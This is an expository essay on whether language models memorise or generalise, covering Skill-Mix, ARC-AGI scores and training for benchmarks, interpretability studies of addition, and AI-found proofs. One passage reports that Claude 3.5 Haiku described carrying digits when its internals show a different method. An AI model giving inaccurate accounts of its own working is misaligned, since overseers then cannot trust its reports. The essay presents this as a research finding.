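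Some models did much worse on Skill-Mix than their other scores suggested. Xwin had just overtaken GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a popular test of written answers, but was far behind it here. Qwen-14B beat LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, but scored lower on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had been "cramming for the leaderboard" by training their models specifically for popular benchmarks. That may well be right for Xwin, but Qwen-14B was only a fifth of LLaMA's size and could simply have been better at maths and code than at this kind of writing.

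### How many combinations were new?

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 skills from 100, so with 100 topics there are about 7.5 billion combinations. If a model compresses English very well, a four-sentence answer takes up perhaps 350 bits. A table with one answer for each combination would then need about 2.6 trillion bits, which a model with a trillion parameters could barely hold. With six skills there are about 119 billion combinations, and the table would need more than ten times that model's capacity.

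Yu and colleagues instead asked whether the training data could have contained the answers. If a piece of text shows a given skill with probability p_s and is about a given topic with probability p_t, and if skills and topics occur independently, then a training set of L pieces contains on average

p_s^k × p_t × L

examples of any one combination. They estimated upper limits for these numbers from RedPajama, a public collection of training text, after leaving out the common skills: 0.0144 for p_s, 0.0022 for p_t and 50 billion for L. The formula then gives the following averages:

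- With four skills, there are about 4.7 examples of each combination, so a success need not be new.
- With five skills, the average is 0.07, so at most 7 combinations in 100 have an example.
- With six skills, the average is 0.001, so at most 1 combination in 1,000 has one.

In the stricter version, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the combinations of five skills. Even if it succeeded on every combination that had an example in its training data, those would account for only 7 of the 12 percentage points, so the other 5 must have come from new combinations. With six skills, it got full marks on 8%, and nearly all of those combinations were new. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had gone beyond being a "stochastic parrot", by which they meant that it could use combinations of skills and topic it hadn't seen in training. They could not show this for any other model.

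The result for five skills is fragile. GPT-4 was tested on only 100 combinations, so its true success rate could be as low as 7%, in which case every success could have used a combination that was already in its training text. OpenAI has not said how much text it used to train GPT-4. If it used ten times the estimated amount, the argument fails for five skills but still works for six.

The weakest assumption is that skills appear in texts independently of one another. A satirical essay that uses one rhetorical device probably uses others. Yu and colleagues checked for independence only between pairs of skills, because checking larger groups would have taken too much computation. If each further skill were about 2.4 times as likely in a text that already showed the earlier ones, there would be about 80 times as many examples of each combination of six as independence predicts (2.4⁵ ≈ 80).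 GPT-4's 8% would then no longer be proof that any of its texts were new. The check on pairs makes that much dependence less likely but does not rule it out.

### Sentences with a blank for the topic

Even if the argument is right and nobody had ever combined those six skills in a text about beekeeping, GPT-4 might still have written its text by filling gaps in sentences it had learned. For example, "My victory is as certain as a stone's fall to the ground" combines metaphor with everyday physics, and a beekeeper could say it about a honey harvest.

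The sentence limit does little to prevent this. With k skills and k − 1 sentences, only one sentence has to show two skills, and each of the others can show one. The 101 skills form 5,050 pairs, so 5,151 sentences, one for each pair and one for each single skill, would cover every combination of any size if each had a blank for the topic. That is far fewer than 7.5 billion answers.

A text put together like this would often be incoherent, and full marks also require that it make sense. But the grading models usually gave the point for making sense to more than 90% of texts, and human graders were less generous. The counting argument is therefore good evidence against memorisation but much weaker evidence against pattern matching by structure. A person writing to such a strict specification might also rely on stock phrases, so a model that uses them may still have some real skill at fitting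 them together.

A theory by Arora and Goyal (2023) gives a reason to expect that models will learn to combine skills. It assumes that each piece of text draws on a few skills chosen at random. A larger model predicts text better, and because the skills are mixed at random, the improvement cannot be limited to the few mixtures in the training data. Under the theory's assumptions, a model ten times as large can handle about twice as many skills at once. The LLaMA-2 results fit this only loosely, as the 7-billion-parameter model's score collapsed at two skills and the 70-billion-parameter model's at three. The theory doesn't define combining skills, so it applies equally to a model that joins ready-made sentences and one that does something cleverer.

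Models can also get better at combining skills through training. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes training smaller models on texts that combined up to three skills, then testing them on up to five. The models improved on the larger combinations and on skills left out of the training. This gain is wider than shallow generalisation on a single set of questions would produce, but it also means that a developer could raise a Skill-Mix score by training for the test. Yu and colleagues foresaw this and published only a tenth of their skills and topics.

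### Translating between invented languages

Memorising stock sentences is of little help in a language that nobody has written in before. Zimmerman and colleagues used three kinds of task with the fictional languages mentioned in the first section.

In the story tasks, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are very rare in English. One version asked for an ordinary English story and told the model not to use the pairs. Another asked for a story in a new language built from the pairs. If models just copy unusual text from the prompt, both versions should produce similar stories. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs typically made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in the ordinary story and 57% in the invented language. OLMo and Qwen (with reasoning) showed similar increases, but Llama's two stories were not reliably different.

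In the verb tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb, marked with the ending -qw, to each verb. Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings, and at first the models often chose related verbs. When also told that the second verb should have an unrelated meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs.

The translation tasks were the hardest. In one, a verb in the first language ends in -qw for the past, -jx for the present and -kz for the future. In the second language, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. So a past-tense verb must change its ending from -qw to -jx, and a model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. There were about 15 such rules, covering words, word order and a metaphor that linked time with family relations. All the models came closer to the right translation than random strings of letters did.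 This is an easy test, because the two languages share their endings, and a model that just copied the original would probably have passed it too.

The last task removed this problem by requiring answers made mostly of numbers and punctuation marks, with no symbols in common with the prompt. Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity to the right answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen occasionally got a translation exactly right.

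Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, to check that nobody had published the tasks before. They found only one of the phrases, in a few unrelated places. They also used a program that predicts the next piece of text by looking up what followed similar wording in those collections. It predicted a piece of the right translation for only one of 12 versions of the prompts.

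These checks make stored answers very unlikely, and a list of common word sequences could not have produced Qwen's exact translations. However, GPT-4o did well with letters but almost completely failed with numbers and punctuation, which suggests that its grasp of a rule depended on familiar symbols. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with unfamiliar number bases. Part of the difficulty may also come from the way models read and write text in chunks, since strange symbols break into many more chunks. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers did not look for the prompts that worked best, so the failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

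### Skill and the speed of learning

Unlike these tests, which state the rule, the ARC-AGI benchmarks require the model to find the rule itself. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first of them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that AI researchers had been measuring skill at particular tasks when they should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at one task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. If two programs play a new game equally well, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10 million, the first learned far more efficiently.

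Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across many tasks. His formula gives a system more credit for learning tasks very different from those it has met before, and less credit the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed. Under this definition, success on many benchmarks does not by itself show intelligence, because the system could have practised for each one.

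Each puzzle in the original test consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one more grid without a partner. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. In the second grid, black squares completely enclosed by green lines have turned yellow, while those inside a shape with a gap have stayed black. The solver has to work out this rule and draw the missing grid, with no options to choose from. Each puzzle has its own rule, built from basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every square has to be right, and each can be any of ten colours, so a small 10 by 10 grid has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers.

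The organisers publish some puzzles and keep others secret. Teams in the yearly competition submit a program that runs without internet access, so the fully private puzzles never leave the organisers' computers. Commercial models run on their developers' computers, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which now manages the tests, uses a separate "semi-private" set for them.

As with GSM1k, unseen puzzles rule out stored answers, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar ones.

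### Three versions

Scores on the first version rose slowly for years, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with much more computation. The foundation noted that OpenAI had trained this model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with harder grid puzzles. Untrained people could solve all of them, but the reasoning models of the time scored below 10%. By mid-2026, the best models scored above 90%.

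ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games instead of grid pairs. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. The score for a completed level is

(human's actions / model's actions)²

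up to a maximum of 1. The human in the formula is the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%. The organisers planned to stop a model after five times as many actions as the human took, which would be worth 4%. The scores below 1% therefore mean that models failed to finish most levels at all.

The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, thought that model's score of 7.8% both terrible and remarkable. It was far below what people manage, but about 18 times the 0.43% of GPT-5.5 from three months earlier. Other models soon overtook it. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, reports in The Decoder, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The standard setup on ARC-AGI-3 is the one the foundation uses to compare companies. The last column gives scores with a company's own software connection.

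| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, company's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 90% | Over 90% | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The large differences between the last two columns are mostly due to memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings enabled.

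Chollet responded, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that software made for the benchmark is not allowed, but general settings open to all customers are fair. This seems right, since a person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a move ago. The early scores therefore understated what the models could do. But software made for one game can be nearly useless on another. Using a program that people had handwritten for a game they knew, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

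The best models no longer need many more actions than people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

### Training for the type of puzzle

Critics object that developers now train for these puzzles. If so, the scores measure skill at ARC-AGI rather than the speed of learning Chollet meant to measure. Practice is in the denominator of his formula, so a model that needed a million similar games to reach 100% would get little credit.

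The case of Claude Opus 5 partly supports the objection. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. It scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%. The ARC Prize team attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning, and saw the model translate a game into algebra, which no earlier model had done.

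Guanghan Ning then tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, as a control. It scored 43.4, roughly level with two other models, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have recognised the type of game rather than learned the rules by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games but says the Witness results can't establish what data Anthropic used. The two benchmarks also use different scales, and a model that goes from failing most levels to finishing them can multiply its ARC-AGI-3 score many times.

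The yearly competition provides clearer evidence of what specialised systems can do. In 2026, the Fields Model system solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from a winning score of 24% the year before. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), it used open-source AI and had no internet access. Faisal reports that another entry, a model with only 76 million parameters that its makers had trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. A model that small has little room for general knowledge. On ARC-AGI-3, the winning entry scored 72.56%, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup, although the competition used its own set of games.

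A system built for these puzzles can do about as well as a leading general model, so a high score alone is weak evidence of general ability. This doesn't show how the general models got their scores. GPT-6.2 Astra can also write software and prove theorems, which Fields Model was not built to do.

New versions of the test offer better evidence, because each works as a control benchmark for the one before. If models had solved the grid puzzles through an ability to learn any new rule quickly, their high scores should have carried over to the games, but at first they largely didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both sets of grid puzzles and 7.8% on the games, or 38.3% with better memory. Some smaller models still show this gap. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and in October DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%.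 These results suggest that skill at grid puzzles is narrower than the test's designers had hoped.

But the games also test abilities that the grids don't, such as exploring, planning and remembering what happened earlier. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of passive reasoning and the third as a test of adapting to new surroundings. A model that is good at finding rules from examples could still be unable to discover them by exploring. The gap is therefore evidence against a single ability that covers everything, but not against a fairly broad ability with limits.

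The leading models then closed the gap within about eight months, compared with more than a year for ARC-AGI-2 and over five for the original test. Faster general progress would explain this, and so would developers' growing efforts to train for a famous benchmark. GPT-6 Astra made a similar leap on Epoch AI's obscure board game, which developers had much less reason to train for, and this is evidence of general progress. Both factors probably contributed, but we can't tell from the scores how much each did.

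The most informative scores on a new version come from models that developers finished before they knew its format. Such scores from March 2025 and March 2026 count against broad ability in the models of those dates, though the poor memory setup in 2026 may explain part of that year's result. According to Faisal, the foundation hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. If models from 2026 do well on it from the first day, training aimed at its format can't be the reason.

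## How models add two numbers

A score of 98 out of 100 on addition questions does not show whether a model stored a table of answers, learned a set of partial rules or learned a complete method. Testing it on new questions doesn't help much when the numbers are small, because there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and a large model could easily store all the answers. Researchers have therefore had to look inside models to find out how they add.

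A language model consists of layers, in which thousands of neurons do most of the calculation. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the output of earlier layers. Researchers can record the activations while a model adds two numbers. They can also intervene by changing some activations to see whether the answer changes.

### A small network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which wraps around the way 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. Their main network used 113 numbers instead of 12, which makes 12,769 possible addition problems. They trained it on 30% of these and tested it on the rest.

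The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, so it had memorised its training data. After about 10,000 passes, its score on those unseen sums suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the new method from the network's weights. The method is easier to follow with ten numbers. Place the numbers 0 to 9 around a dial, 36 degrees apart, so that 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. The two angles add up to 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees. The number at 72 degrees is 2, so 7 + 5 = 2 on this dial.

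The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, two waves that repeat with every full turn, and adds angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer, 2, scores cos 0° = 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score cos 36° ≈ 0.81. A second dial, with consecutive numbers 108 degrees apart, widens the gap because the neighbours score cos 108° ≈ −0.31 on it. Adding the scores from both dials gives the right answer a score of 2 and every other answer at most 0.5. With 113 numbers, the network used five dials.

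Waves in a network's activations could be a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relied on them. Removing any one of the five waves from the network's output made its error much larger. Keeping only the five waves reduced its error by 70%, so the rest of the output was not helping.

They ran similar tests on copies of the network saved during training. At first, the network did not need the waves for its training sums, because it had memorised the answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it depended on the waves increasingly, but its performance on unseen sums stayed poor. That performance jumped afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. So for thousands of passes, the network contained much of a general method that its test score did not reflect.

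The network was tiny and learned only this task, and the result depended on how the researchers trained it. It never generalised without the penalty or something similar, and with enough training sums it generalised without a delay. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which other training settings produced quite different methods for the same task.

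The rotation method can also work for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that small networks learn modular multiplication by turning it into addition. For example, if numbers wrap around at 7, then 3⁴ wraps around to 4 and 3⁵ to 5. Multiplying 4 by 5 then becomes adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. Both 3⁹ and 20, the ordinary product, wrap around to 6.

### A bag of partial rules

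In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that four language models use to do arithmetic, without training the models further. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for nearly all of the model's arithmetic performance. Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern.

When the model calculates 226 − 68 = 158, one active neuron responds to results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Suppose a second neuron does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

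Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 different subtractions of numbers up to 1,000, so it is hardly a stored answer. It does match patterns, but in the properties of the numbers rather than the wording of the question.

The researchers then switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than it fell on other problems. The model could often still answer correctly without one rule because several others supported the same answer. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly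 less support in total.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of 10,000 small sums right, respectively. In all three, the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 lay roughly on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Distance along the helix corresponds to a number's size. Unlike an ordinary spring, which winds around one circle, this helix winds around four, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 and 46 are in the same place because both end in 6.

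Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, much as Nanda and colleagues' network does. To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum and replaced its activations for the first number with ones calculated from the helix for a different number. This shifted the model's answer towards the new total almost as strongly as inserting the real activations for that number. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect.

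However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two rotations. They showed that the model turns helixes for the two numbers into a helix for the total, but the model might do this without the trigonometric formula. The helix for the total also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models.

### Tracing 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced individual answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Single neurons often take part in several unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a stand-in for them made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name. They then followed how some features activated others. For 36 + 59, the model used two paths at once:

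- **Rough size:** features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding such a pair, which activates a feature for totals near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding such a pair, which activates a feature for totals ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. The rough estimate is off by 3, but the method works for any error under 5.

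The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in the table of one-digit sums that children learn by heart. The model therefore uses a little memorisation, but of digit pairs that it can reuse in a great many sums. (Habits like this might help explain why GPT-4 often failed to carry correctly in base nine.)

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Its features showed the same two paths as before, not the procedure it described. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do them through a different process. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about whether it memorised or reasoned.

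The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sums. In one passage, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so it was due to end at minute 45.

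When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year in the *Polymer* citation changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. If the model had recalled the whole year from seeing the citation in training, the year should not have changed this way, so the model must have been calculating at least the last digit.

The model can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to answer 9. But they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and the model answers 27.

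### Do the accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same behaviour. For example, a neuron that responds to every total ending in 5 can be described as following a partial rule or as producing a wave that repeats every ten numbers.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a set of neurons that fits both descriptions. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 28 neurons form groups that respond every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group works out the remainder when the total is divided by its interval. Switching off these 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons instead cut it only to 86%.

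The same neurons help to answer which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than moving six places around the circle in which it represents the months. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from questions about months into ordinary sums, over 60% of the answers were either the expected total, such as 14, or exactly 100 more than that.

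The model's activations do arrange the months in a circle, but the model does not use that circle for the addition. Researchers who only recorded activations could easily have concluded that it did.

The intervention also showed that Llama was better at addition than its score suggested. Llama got many questions wrong when the answer lay more than a year ahead, such as the month twenty months after October. On the questions about months that it got wrong, it had still worked out the right total (30 in this example) in 63% of the interventions, but had failed to turn that total into the right month.

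The answers that were too high by 100 suggest one limit of the method. Every dial repeats after 100 numbers or fewer, so 14 and 114 look the same on all of them, and telling them apart takes some other information. The column method taught in school works for numbers of any length. The dials alone do not, and in that respect they are closer to a bag of rules than to a full algorithm.

Models may have no single method of addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that the heuristic neurons belong to larger circuits that each handle one digit. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition alone and found that whether they represented numbers as waves depended on how the text was split into tokens. When each answer was a single token, the representation also depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

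### The same sum in different words

If models relied on wording, they might use different neurons for a sum in a word problem than for the same sum in symbols. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this by giving three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiplication varied with the format, from 97% in code to 75% in symbols and 65% in words.

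Even so, the model relied heavily on the same small set of neurons in all three formats. Switching them off made its arithmetic much worse in each format, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied these neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications.

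These results are good evidence against a separate method for each wording. They are weaker evidence about why the failed attempts went wrong. The copied activations came from the later layers of the successful attempt, after the answer had been computed, so copying them may just have transferred that answer.

Addition seems to be one of the small, reusable skills in Thomson's theory, since models draw on it in equations, code, calendars and citations.

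### Removing memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the parts of a model that store particular passages from those it uses widely. They estimated how sharply the model's prediction error, averaged over a large sample of text, would rise if they changed its weights in various directions. The average effect is large for directions that many texts depend on and almost zero for those the model needs only to recite a single passage. They removed the directions with small effects from three layers of OLMo 2 7B and tested the model again.

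| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model lost most of its ability to recite but kept nearly all of its logical reasoning, so its scores on those logic tests depended little on the weights it used for recitation.

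In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model still worked out all three numbers correctly, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had either memorised sums or needed specialised weights for exact calculation. The neuron studies make the second explanation more likely, because they found rules that each apply to many sums, but the model may also use stored digit pairs.

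Memorisation and generalisation may be hard to separate completely. Memorisation clearly came first in Nanda and colleagues' network, but *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that the two emerge at about the same time early in a language model's training and seem to depend on each other.

### From sums to harder problems

Addition is unusually easy to study because the answer is often a single token, and researchers can run every small sum and plot how each neuron responds. Few other abilities allow this, but Lindsey and colleagues did trace some simple reasoning outside arithmetic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. The model also used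 a more direct association between Dallas and Austin, so it combined a shortcut with two-step inference.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Their stand-in features also reproduce the model imperfectly. The other language models in these studies are mostly small, and the sums were short enough to answer without written working. A hard proof may take a current model thousands of steps, and nobody has traced a whole one this way. The studies of addition show that models can learn reusable methods from text, but not how much of a long solution comes from such methods rather than from memory.

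## Problems with no published answer

Nobody can yet trace a long proof through a model's neurons to check whether the model had memorised it. A simpler test is to give the model a problem that nobody had solved when its training ended. The training data contained no solution to copy, so memorising the solution cannot explain a correct answer, though the model may have used memorised facts and techniques to reach it.

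This reasoning works only if the answer is new and too complicated to guess. Many famous questions have a yes-or-no answer, which a coin toss gets right half the time, but nobody produces a five-page proof by luck. It can be hard to establish that an answer is new.

### Old answers announced as new

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, objected that the model had only found solutions in the existing literature. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Weil deleted the post.

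Bloom's catalogue has around 1,000 problems, so it's not surprising that some had solutions in papers few people remembered. A model trained on such a paper could reproduce its argument, and most readers would think the argument was new. A famous problem is much less likely to have a forgotten solution, because specialists follow every serious attempt on it.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a result on how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, which is one of Erdős's best-known questions. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, so a model that repeated the literature would have given the wrong answer. According to OpenAI, an internal model found better arrangements, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. This time Bloom signed the companion paper.

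### Two problems in optimisation

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released nine manuscripts by an internal model, two of them about linear programming. Linear programming means finding the best plan under limits that are all simple sums, such as the most profitable mix of products from a fixed stock of materials. The efficient methods already known could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. One manuscript gives a strongly polynomial algorithm, which means the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the number of variables and limits, however many digits the numbers have.

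The other manuscript concerns the shape of the problem. The plans that satisfy all the limits form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions, and the popular simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that on a solid with n faces in d dimensions, any two corners are at most n − d edges apart. A cube has 6 faces in 3 dimensions, and its opposite corners are 3 edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but the greatest distance between its corners was only about 5% over Hirsch's limit. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was the weaker claim that some fixed polynomial in n and d always limits the distance.

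OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing solids whose distances grow faster than any polynomial. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers in the field had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, and most would not have bet either way. She gives the dimension of the smallest solid in the construction as 10 to the power of 10¹⁹, so the model can't have found it by trying examples.

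Mathematicians had also given the problem plenty of attention. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration on it in 2010, and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, a question about patterns in large collections of sets. Neither group settled its problem, but OpenAI's manuscripts later settled both on the same day.

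### An operator with no invariant subspace

Claude's December 2026 solution to the invariant subspace problem is short enough to follow in outline. A linear operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in that space and preserves addition and scaling. For example, the operator that sends (x, y) to (2x, 3y) keeps every point of the horizontal axis on that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace.

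A quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), moves every line in the ordinary plane. But with complex numbers, it sends (1, −i) to (i, 1), which is i times (1, −i), so it keeps the line through the origin and (1, −i) in place. Every operator on a nonzero finite-dimensional complex space likewise keeps at least one line through the origin in place or sends it to zero.

The problem is whether every bounded operator T on ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than zero alone and the whole space. The space ℓ² consists of the infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. It is the standard example of a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. An operator is bounded if it never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor, and a subspace is closed if it contains every list that its members approach.

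The word "closed" makes the problem hard. For any nonzero list x, the finite combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form a collection that T maps into itself and that is never the whole of ℓ². Without the word "closed", the answer would be an easy yes. But a closed collection must also contain all its limits, and adding them may fill the whole space. A counterexample is an operator for which this happens for every nonzero x.

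Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in the 1980s, but only in Banach spaces, where distances need not obey Pythagoras's theorem. For Hilbert spaces, recent claims were mostly that the answer is yes. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 but withdrew their paper because of a gap, and Enflo posted another proof in 2023. A model that repeated these claims would have been wrong, because the answer is no.

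Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains the main idea. Claude built its operator from nilpotent blocks, which are operators on finite-dimensional spaces that send every vector to zero when applied enough times. For example, the rule that sends (a, b, c) to (0, a, b) does this after three applications. Claude linked copies of a block with tiny disturbances, in ever larger spaces, so that the operators approach a limit on ℓ². Each finite block necessarily has invariant subspaces, so the hard part is proving that none survives in the limit. The proof assumes that one does and derives a contradiction.

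Claude built on a construction by OpenAI that solved an easier problem. It read the construction on 5 November and had its own proof by 14 November. OpenAI's operator T has no hyperinvariant subspace, meaning a subspace that every operator commuting with T maps into itself. But OpenAI separated the operator's blocks with projections that commute with T. If P is such a projection, then T(Px) = P(Tx), so T maps the range of P into itself, and that range is an ordinary invariant subspace. OpenAI's operator therefore could not solve the full problem. Claude's main change was to replace the projections with the small disturbances.

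Anthropic's researchers read the proof and released it with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), that version has 3,640 lines. This check doesn't show whether the statement proved is the famous problem or a weaker one, so a person has to compare the statement with the problem.

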